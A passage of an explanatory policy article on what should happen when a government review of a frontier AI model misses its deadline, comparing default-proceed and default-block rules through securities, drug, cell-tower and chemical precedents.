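# What should happen when a government review of a frontier AI model misses its deadline: release or continued hold

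## What a lapse rule is and why a release hold needs one

Many laws make a company wait while a government body reviews what it wants to sell or build. In the United States, a drug maker must wait before testing a new compound on people, and a chemical maker must wait before producing a new substance. Legislators have begun to propose the same for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These laws usually give the reviewer a deadline, but reviewers often miss deadlines. A lapse rule is the part of the law that determines what happens when the reviewer misses the deadline.

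Suppose a developer submits a new model to a federal reviewer on 1 March. The statute bars release during the review and gives the reviewer 30 days. The reviewer's staff ask two questions in the first week, get their answers, and send nothing more. On 31 March the 30 days are over, and the reviewer has neither approved the model nor objected to it. The developer has customers waiting, and its lawyer has to tell the chief executive whether releasing the model that afternoon would be legal.

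Those 30 days are a hold, a period during which a developer may not release a model because a government review is under way. A lapse occurs when the deadline passes without a decision. A default-proceed rule lets the developer release the model after a lapse, while a default-block rule makes the developer keep waiting until the reviewer approves.

Drafters sometimes write the deadline and forget the lapse rule. The lawyer then has to work out the answer from the rest of the text, where small differences in wording can reverse it even if the deadline is 30 days in every version. If the developer may not release the model "until the Secretary approves it", the hold almost certainly continues after a missed deadline. If the developer may not release it "until 30 days after submission", the hold almost certainly ends on schedule, even without a decision. The statute in the example bars release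 while the review is under way, which could be read either way. One side will argue that the review ended when its time ran out, the other that a review nobody has finished is still going on.

### Four legal effects of silence

The two defaults describe who has to wait, but they don't specify the legal effect of a reviewer's failure to decide on time. American law already treats such a failure in four different ways.

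When a government body misses a deadline to decide a request, the law can treat the request as granted. Lawyers call this deemed approval. For example, phone companies often ask a town for permission to add equipment to an existing tower. Under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, if the town has not decided within 60 days, the request counts as granted once the company notifies the town in writing.

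A rule can also let a waiting period expire without treating the government's silence as approval. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the federal competition authorities and usually wait 30 days. If the authorities take no step in that time, the companies may close the deal, but the government can still sue later to undo it. If an official objected after a model's release, a developer whose waiting period had expired could say only that nobody had stopped it in time, whereas a deemed approval would have given it a permission to cite.

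A more cautious design gives the applicant a presumption to use in court. In 2009 the FCC ruled that a local government that takes more than 150 days to decide on an application for a new cell tower is presumed to have failed to act within a reasonable time. The company still has no permit on day 151, but it can sue, and the town then has to persuade a judge that it needed longer.

Finally, silence can leave the applicant's position unchanged, so that its only remedy is to ask a court to order a decision. Generic drug applications worked this way in the Barr Laboratories case, described below. This is also the likely result wherever a statute requires approval and sets a deadline for it but does not say what happens if the deadline is missed. Several European countries have general statutes on what an authority's silence means, but US federal law has no such rule for new applications, so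 each statute needs its own.

### What a court does about a late agency

Without a lapse rule, an applicant has to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies work. The Act requires agencies to conclude matters within a reasonable time, and it lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. *Agency Delay*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that a court can order an agency to decide but cannot dictate the decision. *Deadlines in administrative law*, by Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, concludes that essentially the only remedy is an order to act within a specified time. So a developer that wins a lawsuit over a missed deadline gets a second deadline, and the agency may still refuse release.

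It may not even get that. The D.C. Circuit's *In Re Barr Laboratories, Inc* (1991) is relevant because it concerned applications for a product, as a model review would. Congress had told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve or disapprove generic drug applications within 180 days. Barr, a generic drug maker, asked the court to make the FDA act on 23 applications. Barr calculated that the FDA had taken an average of 336 days on its past applications. The FDA put the average at 262 days and expected some pending applications to take between 389 and 669. It blamed a scandal in its generic drug division, which had forced out some employees and pulled others away from their usual work.

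The government argued that the deadline was only "directory", a sort of recommendation, because Congress had specified no consequence for missing it. The judges rejected this and held that the FDA had broken the law, but they gave Barr no remedy, so missing the deadline still had no consequence. They reasoned that, with a fixed number of staff at the FDA, an order in Barr's favour would move Barr to the front of the queue and push every other applicant back one place.

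Courts differ in how strictly they enforce deadlines that a statute sets for an agency. The D.C. Circuit weighs six considerations before ordering an agency to act, including whether Congress set a timetable, whether the delay threatens health or only money, and what other work the agency would have to put off. The Tenth, Ninth and Fourth Circuits are stricter and hold that a court must order the agency to act whenever it has missed a statutory deadline. In *Compelling Compliance*, Sylvester argues for the stricter view because a deadline is part of Congress's instruction, and judges should not weigh it against other considerations. But Sylvester also notes that many statutes send challenges to agency action to the D.C. Circuit, often exclusively. Unless Congress chose another court, challenges under an AI statute could easily end up there too.

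A frontier developer might do better than Barr did. The queue argument is much weaker if the reviewer has only a handful of models to review. The D.C. Circuit also indicated that it could have helped an applicant whom the agency had singled out for bad treatment, a claim Barr raised too late. But in Barr's case, 56 days passed between the oral argument and the decision, nearly twice the length of a 30-day hold, and that excludes the time needed to write the briefs. Suing for a decision is therefore close to useless when the whole review should take a month, though it makes some sense when the delay runs to years.

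An agency under pressure can also meet a deadline without finishing its review. Barr alleged that the FDA sometimes waited until the end of the 180 days and then provisionally denied an application on a spurious technicality. The court never had to decide whether that was true, but a reviewer whose tests are unfinished at the deadline has an incentive to refuse, because a refusal meets the deadline.

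A clear rule also protects the public, because a valid refusal may come after the model has been released. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brock v. Pierce County*, an agency that misses a deadline keeps its power to act unless Congress clearly provided otherwise. Sylvester traces this to an old principle that the public should not suffer because officials neglected their duty. So if the reviewer in the example refuses the model on 10 April, it has probably acted within its powers. But if the developer read the statute as freeing it on 31 March and released the model that day, the refusal comes ten days after the release. If the developer released open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, no order can recall the copies.

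### How often agencies are late

A lapse rule matters mainly because reviewers cannot be relied on to decide in time. In 1978, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work and recommends improvements, reported "a substantial degree of noncompliance with all the statutory time limits studied" in its Recommendation 78-3, *Time Limits on Agency Actions*. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites this finding alongside later and larger counts.

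Federal agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total, according to data Sylvester cites. Congress's auditors found in 2005 that the Environmental Protection Agency had been late with 256 of 338 actions required under the Clean Air Act. In figures from Gersen and O'Connell that Wu reproduces, agencies completed actions about 386 days after the deadline on average, and significant actions about 508 days after. Deadlines still sped up the writing of rules by around 100 days on average.

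Most of these numbers describe agencies writing regulations, which commonly takes one to two years and involves public comment. Deciding a single application is a smaller task, so the rate of missed deadlines under the Clean Air Act can't be used to predict how often an AI reviewer would be late. But the causes of lateness carry over. Agencies run short of staff, and legislators choose dates for political reasons without knowing how long the work takes. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress asked for more than 400 new financial rules within a year, and according to Wu, agencies had written only 224 of them by May 2023. A law on frontier models would give a new kind of technical review to a new or newly enlarged office, quite possibly after an alarming incident. Given this record, a drafter can't safely assume that the office will always finish by day 30.

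### What changes when the law names a consequence

Congress has occasionally written lapse rules, called hammer provisions, for agencies' own rulemaking. In 1984 it provided that if the Environmental Protection Agency did not regulate certain methods of disposing of hazardous waste in time, those methods would become illegal. In 1990 it provided that if the FDA did not finish its food labelling rules within 24 months, its proposed rules would become final. Nobody needs to sue to enforce a hammer provision, because the consequence takes effect automatically. In a 2018 review, the Congressional Research Service found no reported decision on a suit to compel action by an agency subject to one.

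Hammers appear to make agencies decide on time, but the Congressional Research Service describes a case study in which the agency neglected other duties, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably had too little time for some of the scientific questions. An AI reviewer working under a default-proceed rule could have the same problems. Sylvester prefers ordinary deadlines, strictly enforced by judges, to any kind of hammer. That is reasonable for a regulation that is two years late, but courts are too slow to enforce the deadline on a 30-day hold.

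The consequence of missing a deadline also changes how people behave before it arrives. *Statutory Hammers* (Lipton 2026) compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict standards that would apply automatically if the regulator issued no rules within 18 months. Lenders supplied data and arguments, the regulator adjusted its rules in response, and no lawsuits followed. For debit card fees, Congress required only that fees be "reasonable and proportional" and wrote no fallback. Banks could challenge the rule knowing that if it was struck down, they would face no limit, and litigation over it was still going on in 2026. Lipton is an advocate who chose both examples, and mortgages differ from card fees in many other ways. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and Lipton names AI as a field where Congress will be tempted to leave the hard decisions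 to agencies without a fallback.

The same reasoning applies to a release hold. Under default-proceed, the reviewer has a strong reason to hurry, but the developer gains if time runs out and so has little reason to answer difficult questions quickly. Under default-block, the developer will answer promptly, but the reviewer faces no legal consequence for delaying. The lapse rule therefore affects how often reviews miss their deadlines, as well as what happens when they do.

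### The choices a drafter faces

In the United States the question is unsettled. WilmerHale's client note, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, explains that review is formally voluntary under a June 2026 executive order. The order provides for government access of up to 30 days and leaves the release date to the developer. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) already describes the arrangement as de facto licensing.

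Anyone who writes a binding version has to make a series of choices, and the early ones constrain the later ones:

1. Whether silence frees the developer or blocks it. Securities, drug, chemical, telecoms and energy law offer working examples of both, and the answer depends on how the harm of a wrongful release compares with the cost of a needless delay.
2. When the clock starts, what stops it, and what counts as a decision in time. A default-proceed rule with a clock that the reviewer can stop at will is default-block in practice.
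3. What happens when the reviewer cannot act at all, because the government has shut down, a vote has tied or the posts are empty.
4. What a silent approval permits the developer to do, and how the government can withdraw it.
5. Whether a default-block rule can survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.
6. How the rule fits with the AI orders and bills already in existence, some of which have deadlines of their own.
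7. What words to use, and whether they still give a sensible answer when someone tries them on an awkward case.

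## Rules under which silence lets the applicant proceed

Default-proceed rules are common in American law. Congress wrote one for the sale of securities in 1933. The FDA applies one to the first tests of a drug in people, and the FCC has tried several for cell towers when local governments are slow to approve them. Once the deadline passes, the applicant may have a full right to sell, a narrow permission to run a trial, or only a good argument to put to a judge, depending on the rule.

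### Securities: a 20-day right that companies give up

A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business, finances and risks. It cannot complete any sales until the statement takes effect. Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act, the statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing even if the SEC has made no decision, or earlier if the SEC agrees.

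If a company files a registration statement on the afternoon of 1 March, the statement takes effect at 5:30 p.m. on 20 March, because SEC rules count weekends and holidays and start each day at 5:30 p.m. (Lynn, 2025, *Government Shutdown Blues*). But if the company corrects a figure on the afternoon of 15 March, the law treats the whole statement as filed that day, and the effective date moves to 3 April. An amendment resets the date unless the SEC consented to it or ordered it.

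The SEC can also block a registration statement that looks incomplete or inaccurate on its face until the company fixes it. To do so, the SEC must notify the company within ten days of filing and hold a hearing within another ten. If it misses the notice deadline, it can no longer block the statement this way, but it can still suspend the registration later with a stop order.

In ordinary times, companies hardly ever use the 20-day right. *SEC Shutdown*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that they put a standard passage called a delaying amendment on the cover page. Through this passage, the company amends its statement on whatever dates are needed to keep it from taking effect until the SEC declares it effective. Each amendment restarts the 20 days, so the statement does not take effect automatically.

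Much of the reason is that a company wants to set its share price at the last moment, once its bankers have sounded out investors. SEC Rule 430A lets a registration statement take effect with a price range, and the company adds the actual price afterwards. But the law firm Skadden points out that the rule covers only statements the SEC has declared effective, not those that take effect because time has passed. A company relying on the 20 days would therefore normally have to fix its price almost three weeks before selling. If the market moved and the company changed the price, the 20 days would start again.

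SEC staff also send questions and criticisms about the filing, and the company answers by changing the document, which restarts the 20-day count. A company could ignore the comments and let the 20 days run, but it would then be selling shares under a document its regulator had criticised, and it would risk a stop order. Latham & Watkins advise removing the delaying amendment only after the company has cleared all significant comments.

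A company can still revive the right by filing one prescribed sentence. Its statement then takes effect 20 days later, whether or not the SEC has finished reviewing it. Companies have done this when government shutdowns closed the SEC, but Lynn recalls that many restored the delaying amendment when the SEC reopened in 2019.

So a statute that lets applicants proceed by default can, in practice, block them until the regulator approves. Companies wait for the SEC's approval, though Congress never told them to, because an express declaration allows flexible pricing, which silence does not, and because few want a dispute with their regulator during a share sale.

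A government reviewer of AI models could gain the power to extend its own deadline without anyone intending it. Suppose a statute lets a developer release a model after 30 days without a decision, but federal agencies may buy only models that the reviewer has expressly cleared. Developers that sell to the government would sign any waiver of the deadline the reviewer requested, so the deadline would no longer bind it. A rule that restarts the 30 days whenever a submission changes could have the same effect. If the reviewer finds a weakness on day 25 and the developer retrains the model to remove it, the developer must wait another 30 days, so it might prefer to leave the weakness in place.

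A drafter who wants the deadline to be binding should therefore attach the same benefits to silence as to clearance, and should list the changes that restart the review period. Other drafters might choose to copy the securities arrangement, which gives the reviewer as long as it needs in ordinary cases but lets an impatient applicant force an outcome within a fixed time. An applicant could not do this under a true default-block rule.

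Only some of this applies to frontier AI models. The SEC checks whether a company has told investors what the law requires, not whether the shares are a good buy. Investors choose to take the risk and can sue if the company misled them. Reviewers of a frontier model would judge whether it endangers people who never chose to use it.

### Investigational drugs: what a sponsor may do on day 31

Before testing a new compound on people, a trial's sponsor (the company or university behind it) sends the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the IND goes into effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA notifies the sponsor of a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial from starting or continuing. The FDA can also tell the sponsor it may start sooner.

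If the FDA receives an IND application on 1 March and has not imposed a hold by 31 March, the IND is in effect. The agency's acknowledgement gives the date of receipt, and *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities*, from the ethics-review firm Advarra, tells sponsors to count from that date. The sponsor does not have to file anything more or announce that it is relying on the deadline, and it usually gets no letter saying it may proceed. *Can a Protocol Get IRB Approval During the 30-Day IND Waiting Period*, from WCG, another ethics-review firm, describes the normal signal as "no news is good news".

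Drug sponsors routinely rely on silence, which companies selling shares almost never do. Sponsors probably do so because they lose nothing by it. An IND that takes effect through silence has the same force as one the FDA expressly allows, so a sponsor has no reason to give up its deadline in exchange for a letter.

According to eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the government's online text of the rules, an IND that is in effect exempts the drug from the approval it would otherwise need before shipment. The exemption covers only clinical investigation, so the sponsor still cannot market the drug. The sponsor and the doctors who run the trial must also follow the rules on informed consent and ethics board review. If the board has not approved the trial by day 31, the trial cannot start, regardless of whether the FDA has acted.

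A small, monitored trial suits this default because a mistaken start does limited damage. Under FDA rules, a first-phase trial usually has 20 to 80 participants. They agree to take part after hearing about the risks, and doctors watch them for side effects. The investigators keep control of the drug, and the FDA can still stop the trial by imposing a hold later. The case for this default is weaker for large late-stage trials, which use the same kind of application, but by then the FDA normally has results from earlier, smaller trials.

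The default also depends on how fast the FDA can object. When the agency was writing its procedures, one commenter wanted every sponsor to be able to talk to the reviewing official before a hold took effect. Another wanted most holds delayed until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA replied in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its procedures had to suit a process that gives reviewers little time to decide. This seems right because, if the applicant may start on day 31, an objection on day 29 is useless unless it takes effect immediately. If an AI statute let developers release a model after 30 days of silence but also let them appeal before any objection took effect, nearly every contested model would be released.

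The FDA makes an exception for emergency research on patients who cannot consent, for example because they are unconscious. Under the regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces, the sponsor of such a trial needs the FDA's prior written authorisation. The FDA has the same 30 days to decide, but if it says nothing, the trial cannot begin. The FDA therefore uses default-block where consent, one of the usual safeguards, is missing.

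A frontier AI statute could divide releases along similar lines. A developer that gives a few hundred vetted testers access through its own servers can log what they do and cut them off, so the release is a lot like an early drug trial. A public release looks more like the emergency research, since most of the people a dangerous model could harm have not agreed to the risk. An open-weight release is even less like a monitored trial, because the developer cannot take the weights back.

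### Cell towers: three consequences for a missed shot clock

Phone companies need local permission to put up towers and antennas, and some towns are very slow to give it. In 1996 Congress told state and local governments to act on such requests "within a reasonable period of time" and let applicants sue within 30 days of a failure to act. It did not define a reasonable period, so nobody could tell when silence became a failure to act.

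The FCC responded with shot clocks, which are deadlines for deciding an application. It has since attached three different consequences to missing one. *Build America* (2025), an FCC notice asking for comments on new wireless rules, reviews their history.

In 2009 the FCC chose the presumption described earlier, which helps a company in court but doesn't give it a permit. A company that keeps waiting for a late answer can miss the 30 days it has to sue. The FCC set deadlines of 150 days for new towers and 90 days for adding equipment to an existing structure. The Fifth Circuit upheld the ruling in *City of Arlington v. FCC*, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 2013.

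Congress went further in 2012, providing that a local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a company's request to add, remove or replace equipment on an existing tower if the work doesn't substantially change the tower's dimensions. Under a 2014 FCC rule, if the local government doesn't act within 60 days, the request is deemed approved, and the approval takes effect when the company notifies the local government in writing.

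Local governments objected that this forced them to carry out a federal programme, which the Constitution does not allow. The Fourth Circuit upheld the rules in *Montgomery County v. FCC* (2015), because a town does not have to do anything if federal law itself grants the application. A federal AI law would not face this objection, since it would attach a consequence to a federal agency's silence.

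Deemed approval is easy to defend for these requests because the law requires the town to approve any request that qualifies, so deemed approval grants what the town already had to grant. A government reviewer of a frontier AI model would have to judge how dangerous the model is, and a missed deadline would not show what the reviewer would have decided.

The rule also shifts the dispute to whether a request qualifies. A request doesn't qualify if the change is substantial, and a change is substantial if it exceeds set limits on height or girth, involves digging outside the site, or defeats a disguise, for example by making a fake pine tree no longer look like a tree. The FCC tried to clarify the disguise test in 2020, but the Ninth Circuit sent that clarification back in 2024 because the FCC had skipped required public comment. A company that writes to the town on day 61 may therefore still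 have to prove that the 60-day rule covered its project.

The nearest AI equivalent is a minor update to a model that the reviewer has already cleared. Deemed approval after a short silence might be reasonable for such an update. But developers and reviewers would argue about what "minor" means, and a developer that mistook a major update for a minor one would release an unreviewed model.

In 2018 the FCC set deadlines for local governments to review small cells, antennas of up to three cubic feet that companies often mount on street lights and utility poles. It allowed 60 days for a small cell on an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new structure. The FCC did not adopt deemed approval, but it strengthened the presumption against local governments that miss the deadline. They are presumed to have failed to act and to have broken a separate ban on prohibiting wireless service. The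 FCC expected them either to issue the permits without further delay or to lose quickly in court.

The FCC conceded that "there may be merit" in deemed approval and said it could reconsider the idea if the new deadlines proved insufficient. Wireless companies challenged its decision not to adopt deemed approval. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020) because the FCC had reasonably explained why it expected the new deadlines to reduce delay.

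Court decisions since then have been mixed. In 2022 a federal court in New York found that the town of Colonie had missed the deadline and ordered it to approve AT&T's application immediately. A year later a court in California agreed with Verizon that Berkeley had also missed its deadline, but it put off deciding on a remedy until it had resolved another claim in the case, so Verizon still could not build.

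Cambridge, Massachusetts, denied an application as incomplete on the last day of a period that both sides had agreed to extend, and a court held that this did not break the shot clock rules. Barr had accused the FDA of much the same tactic with generic drugs. None of the FCC's three consequences deals with this problem, because a denial on the last day still meets the deadline.

Two other rules the FCC mentions offer options beyond these three. A Virginia statute requires local governments to approve or disapprove certain applications by a deadline. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that a county that misses the deadline loses the power to act at all, so it cannot issue a late refusal, as federal agencies usually still can. Under the gentler rule for cable franchises, if a local authority does not decide within 90 or 180 days, depending on the applicant, the application counts as granted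 on an interim basis and the company may begin service. An interim grant would suit a model that stays on the developer's servers, but it would mean little for open weights, which cannot be recalled once released.

### What became of the 2025 proposal

On 30 September 2025 the FCC asked whether it should reconsider its 2018 decision and extend deemed approval to missed review deadlines ("shot clocks") more generally. It did not propose a rule outright, but asked whether the existing deadlines were working and what legal basis it would have for treating silence as approval.

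Local governments replied that the clocks' results did not justify extending them. NATOA's *Joint Comments in FCC Wireless NPRM*, filed on their behalf, argues that there is little credible evidence of more or better building under the 2018 rules. It adds that companies have not built faster in states that limited local control than in states that preserved it. However, the industry group CTIA, which the FCC cites, credits the 2018 reforms with 110% growth in small cells.

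Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Phone companies were rolling out 5G during the same years and would have built many small cells anyway, while the states that limited local control may already have been harder to build in. Shot clocks have existed for some 17 years, but these figures don't show whether deemed approval speeds up construction more than a presumption does.

The FCC appears not to have issued a final order by early December 2026. Its June 2026 proposal for cables and other wireline networks, *Build America* (2026), suggests some reluctance to adopt deemed approval. The proposal would give local governments 120 days to issue every permission a project needs. Several companies and trade groups had asked for deemed approval, but the FCC declined to propose it "at this time" and instead chose another presumption that local governments could rebut.

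The FCC gave two reasons. First, many local governments already decide within 120 days, so it expected a presumption to be enough for the rest. Second, it doubted that it could order a town to grant a permit, because the statute lets it override local rules that block telecoms service but does not expressly give it that power. The FCC said it might return to the question if commenters could point to a source of authority. In November, industry and local governments still firmly disagreed, according to *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting* (Neenan, 2026).

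Local governments had also raised the queue problem that decided the Barr case, arguing in a filing the FCC quotes that other applicants wait longer whenever federal rules put telecoms companies first. The city of Arlington received about 65 applications for wireless towers a year and approved all but one, yet companies abandoned 43 or left them incomplete. When missing a deadline has a severe consequence, officials give priority to the applicants the deadline protects, including those who never use their permits.

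Congress could settle the question of authority but has not. The American Broadband Deployment Act would have written deemed approval into statute for a range of local permits. NSDA's *April 21, 2026 American Broadband Deployment Update* (2026) reports that associations of cities and counties opposed the bill and that House leaders cancelled a planned vote on it in April 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Buddy Carter, said on 2 December that it would not pass this session, according to Neenan's *Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill* (2026). A separate permitting package had passed the House the day before and went to the President. The Senate's version of that package includes only a small part of Carter's bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Buddy Carter Brings Stalled Shot Clock Bill* (2026).

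The FCC's doubts about its authority have little bearing on a federal AI statute, because Congress can decide what legal effect a federal reviewer's silence has. The political history is more relevant. Deemed approval has met enough resistance, even for antennas on street lights, that the FCC has confined it to changes local governments had no right to refuse.

The table sets out what each rule gives an applicant after a lapse, leaving aside any pauses in the clock.

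| Application | Who must act | By when | What silence grants | What the applicant must do to claim it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities registration | SEC | 5:30 p.m. on the 20th day after filing, or after the latest amendment that restarts the count | An effective registration, so the company may sell | Omit or withdraw the delaying amendment, and avoid further changes |
| Ordinary drug trial | FDA | 30 days after it receives the application | Permission to run the trial, but not to market the drug | File nothing more with the FDA, but obtain ethics board approval |
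| Emergency drug trial without consent | FDA | 30 days after it receives the application | Nothing | Wait for written authorisation |
| New cell tower (2009 rule) | Local government | 150 days | A presumption that the government failed to act in a reasonable time | Sue within 30 days |
| Minor change to an existing tower (2014 rule) | Local government | 60 days | Deemed approval | Notify the government in writing after the deadline |
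| Small cell (2018 rule) | Local government | 60 days on an existing structure, 90 days on a new one | Presumptions that the government failed to act and unlawfully prohibited service | Sue within 30 days and ask the court to order the permits |

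## Rules under which silence keeps a product off the market

Default-block rules require affirmative clearance, an express decision by the reviewer that permits release. Congress has twice switched from letting a product onto the market when the reviewer is silent to requiring affirmative clearance, for drugs in 1962 and for new chemicals in 2016. The agency and the industry stayed the same each time, so these changes are about as close as American law gets to a test of the default itself. But Congress changed other rules in the same statutes, which makes it hard to isolate the default's effect.

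### Drugs: from 60 days of silence to express approval

In 1937 the company Massengill sold a liquid medicine without testing it for toxicity, and the medicine killed 107 people. Massengill's only offence was to call the product an elixir, a word reserved for solutions containing alcohol, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Congress responded with a 1938 law that made companies file an application with the FDA before marketing a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to reject the application if it was not satisfied that the drug was safe, and if it did nothing in that time, the company could start selling the drug.

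In 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, its newest reviewer, because her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. It was the second application she had handled, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

All three people who examined the file found problems. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, a chemist found mistakes in the translation of the German documents, and a pharmacologist doubted the animal studies because animals absorb thalidomide poorly. Kelsey, the medical officer, judged the clinical studies incomplete.

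Kelsey told the company that its application was incomplete, which neither approved nor rejected the drug. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that this reset the clock to 60 more days. She kept asking for evidence, and the clock restarted several times, as FDA historian John Swann recounts in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). By late 1961 it was clear that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application, according to Global Health Now.

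The default-proceed rule in the 1938 law kept thalidomide off the market because the reviewer could restart the 60-day period whenever she found a gap in the evidence. But this required someone to find a new fault, and write to the company about it, every 60 days. If a busier or more deferential official had let the deadline pass, the company could have sold the drug legally from day 61, which is why the case seems to support default-block.

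Kelsey's delay was also useful because patients in other countries were already taking the drug, and doctors there discovered the harm while she waited. An unreleased frontier model produces no evidence from public use, so reviewers who hold it back learn only from their own tests. Extra weeks of review help much less if the reviewers have no staff or computing power to use them.

The hold covered only sales. The law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing without the FDA's permission, and Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors that way. The reforms that followed created the investigational drug application. An AI statute that bars "release" but not large trials with selected customers would have the same gap.

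Since Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962, a company has needed the FDA's express approval to market a new drug. The amended law gave the FDA 180 days either to approve an application or to offer the company a hearing on why it should not be refused. If the FDA misses that deadline, the company still cannot sell the drug. Barr's generic drugs were delayed under the same kind of deadline.

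### What the 1962 change cost

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the harm done by the amendments, using a model that predicted the number of new drugs each year from the earlier size of the prescription market. The model fitted the years before 1962 well, so he used it to forecast how many drugs would have appeared afterwards under the old law. Companies introduced around 40 new drugs a year before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards, far below the forecast. Peltzman attributed nearly all of the shortfall to the amendments. He also found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had dropped, and concluded that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from protection against ineffective ones.

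Critics offered other explanations. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and companies may already have made the easier discoveries. Many of the missing drugs might also have been minor variants of existing ones, in which case patients lost little. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had introduced a safety review in the 1960s but did not yet require proof that drugs worked. Over the decade, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the American amendments must explain a good part of the decline, though the amendments probably explain much of the difference between the two countries.

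Even a perfect estimate of the amendments' effect would not isolate the effect of the lapse rule, because the 1962 law also made companies prove that a drug worked. Before, they had to show only that it was safe. Proving that a drug works usually requires large controlled trials that take years, so companies would have introduced fewer drugs even if silence had still counted as permission. The FDA could also hold back a doubtful drug under the old law by finding the application incomplete, as Kelsey did, so the new default mattered most for drugs on which the FDA had no strong view. The new default probably accounts for only a small part of Peltzman's figure, though the data can't show how small.

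People who cite Peltzman against a default-block rule for AI are therefore citing the harm done by a tougher standard of proof. That harm still matters to a drafter. A statute that requires an official's signature has to specify what the signature certifies, so affirmative clearance tends to come with a tougher standard.

### Chemicals: from 90 days of silence to a required finding

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice. It could start production 90 days later unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. The Government Accountability Office's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) reports that EPA made a formal determination on only about 20% of submissions before 2016.

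The other 80% went onto the market after EPA stayed silent. Michal Freedhoff ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden and had helped negotiate the 2016 law as a congressional aide. In *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff*, Freedhoff (2026) told a Senate committee that EPA had sometimes taken a quick look and felt confident that the chemical was safe. At other times it did not know enough to be sure, and the 90 days ran out before it could act. A customer or a neighbour of the factory could not have told which had happened with a given chemical.

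In 2016 the Lautenberg Act reversed the default but kept the 90-day deadline. A company may now make a new chemical only after EPA has determined what risk it poses and has taken any protective steps the determination requires.

EPA has rarely met the 90-day deadline. The table uses GAO's figures to show how long the agency took, by the year it finished each review. The last column covers new commercial microorganisms, which companies report to EPA under the same Act and with the same deadline.

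| Year finished | Chemicals: within 90 days | Chemicals: 181 days or more | Microorganisms: within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 53% | 93% |
| 2018 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8% | 70% | 92% |
| 2021 | 6% | 71% | 97% |
| 2022 (to 16 May) | 0% | 90% | 65% |

These percentages leave out reviews that EPA had not finished. In May 2022 it was still working on 10% of the premanufacture notices it had received in 2018, 27% of those from 2020 and 79% of those from 2021.

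AFPM, a trade group for American refiners and petrochemical makers, states that EPA completed 65% of its reviews on time in 2016 and none in 2022. But GAO's data for 2016 begin on 22 June, when the new law took effect, so the 2016 figure does not describe the old law. The data also stop 192 days later, so any review that both began and ended in that window was bound to look quick. The 2022 figure covers only 20 completed chemical reviews and leaves out reviews of microorganisms, most of which EPA completed on time.

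Before 2016 a company could begin production on day 91 unless EPA acted or the company agreed to wait. After 2016 most companies waited more than 180 days. The wait clearly got longer, but it is harder to tell how much of the increase the new default caused.

Part of the delay came from the extra work the default created. When silence counted as permission, EPA could clear an easy chemical by doing nothing and spend its time on the doubtful ones. It used to make formal determinations on only a fifth of submissions, and now it has to make and record a finding for every chemical. Freedhoff recalls career staff saying they were shocked by how much the final law changed their jobs, after hearing during the negotiations that it would change little.

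Congress did not fund the extra work. EPA's budget request for the programme stayed roughly level from 2016 to 2022, and the agency estimated that its new chemicals programme had half the resources it needed. By June 2022 the division had two human health assessors, who are critical to completing a review. EPA also blamed companies for sending information late, which forced it to redo risk assessments, sometimes several times for one chemical.

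A 2016 law also changed the legal test. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified for an industry coalition, attributes the delays to vague terms in that law, such as whether a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* summarises his argument that these terms led EPA to find a possible risk in the vast majority of new chemicals and restrict them. Engler works for Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that advises chemical companies. But his explanation is compatible with the staffing one, because every review takes longer under a vague standard and the queue grows when few staff are available to do the reviews.

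The figures for microorganisms are more encouraging for default-block. EPA reviewed them under the same Act, and silence blocked them in the same way, yet the agency finished between 65% and 97% of its reviews on time each year. It had only a few dozen a year and allowed most of the microorganisms without restrictions. So default-block does not by itself make a reviewer late. A frontier AI office would have a similarly small number of cases, whereas EPA receives about 500 chemical notices and other applications a year. But the AI office's cases would be much less routine than a new strain of a familiar microbe, so the microorganism record is only limited evidence that the office would meet its deadlines.

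### Deadlines that nobody officially missed

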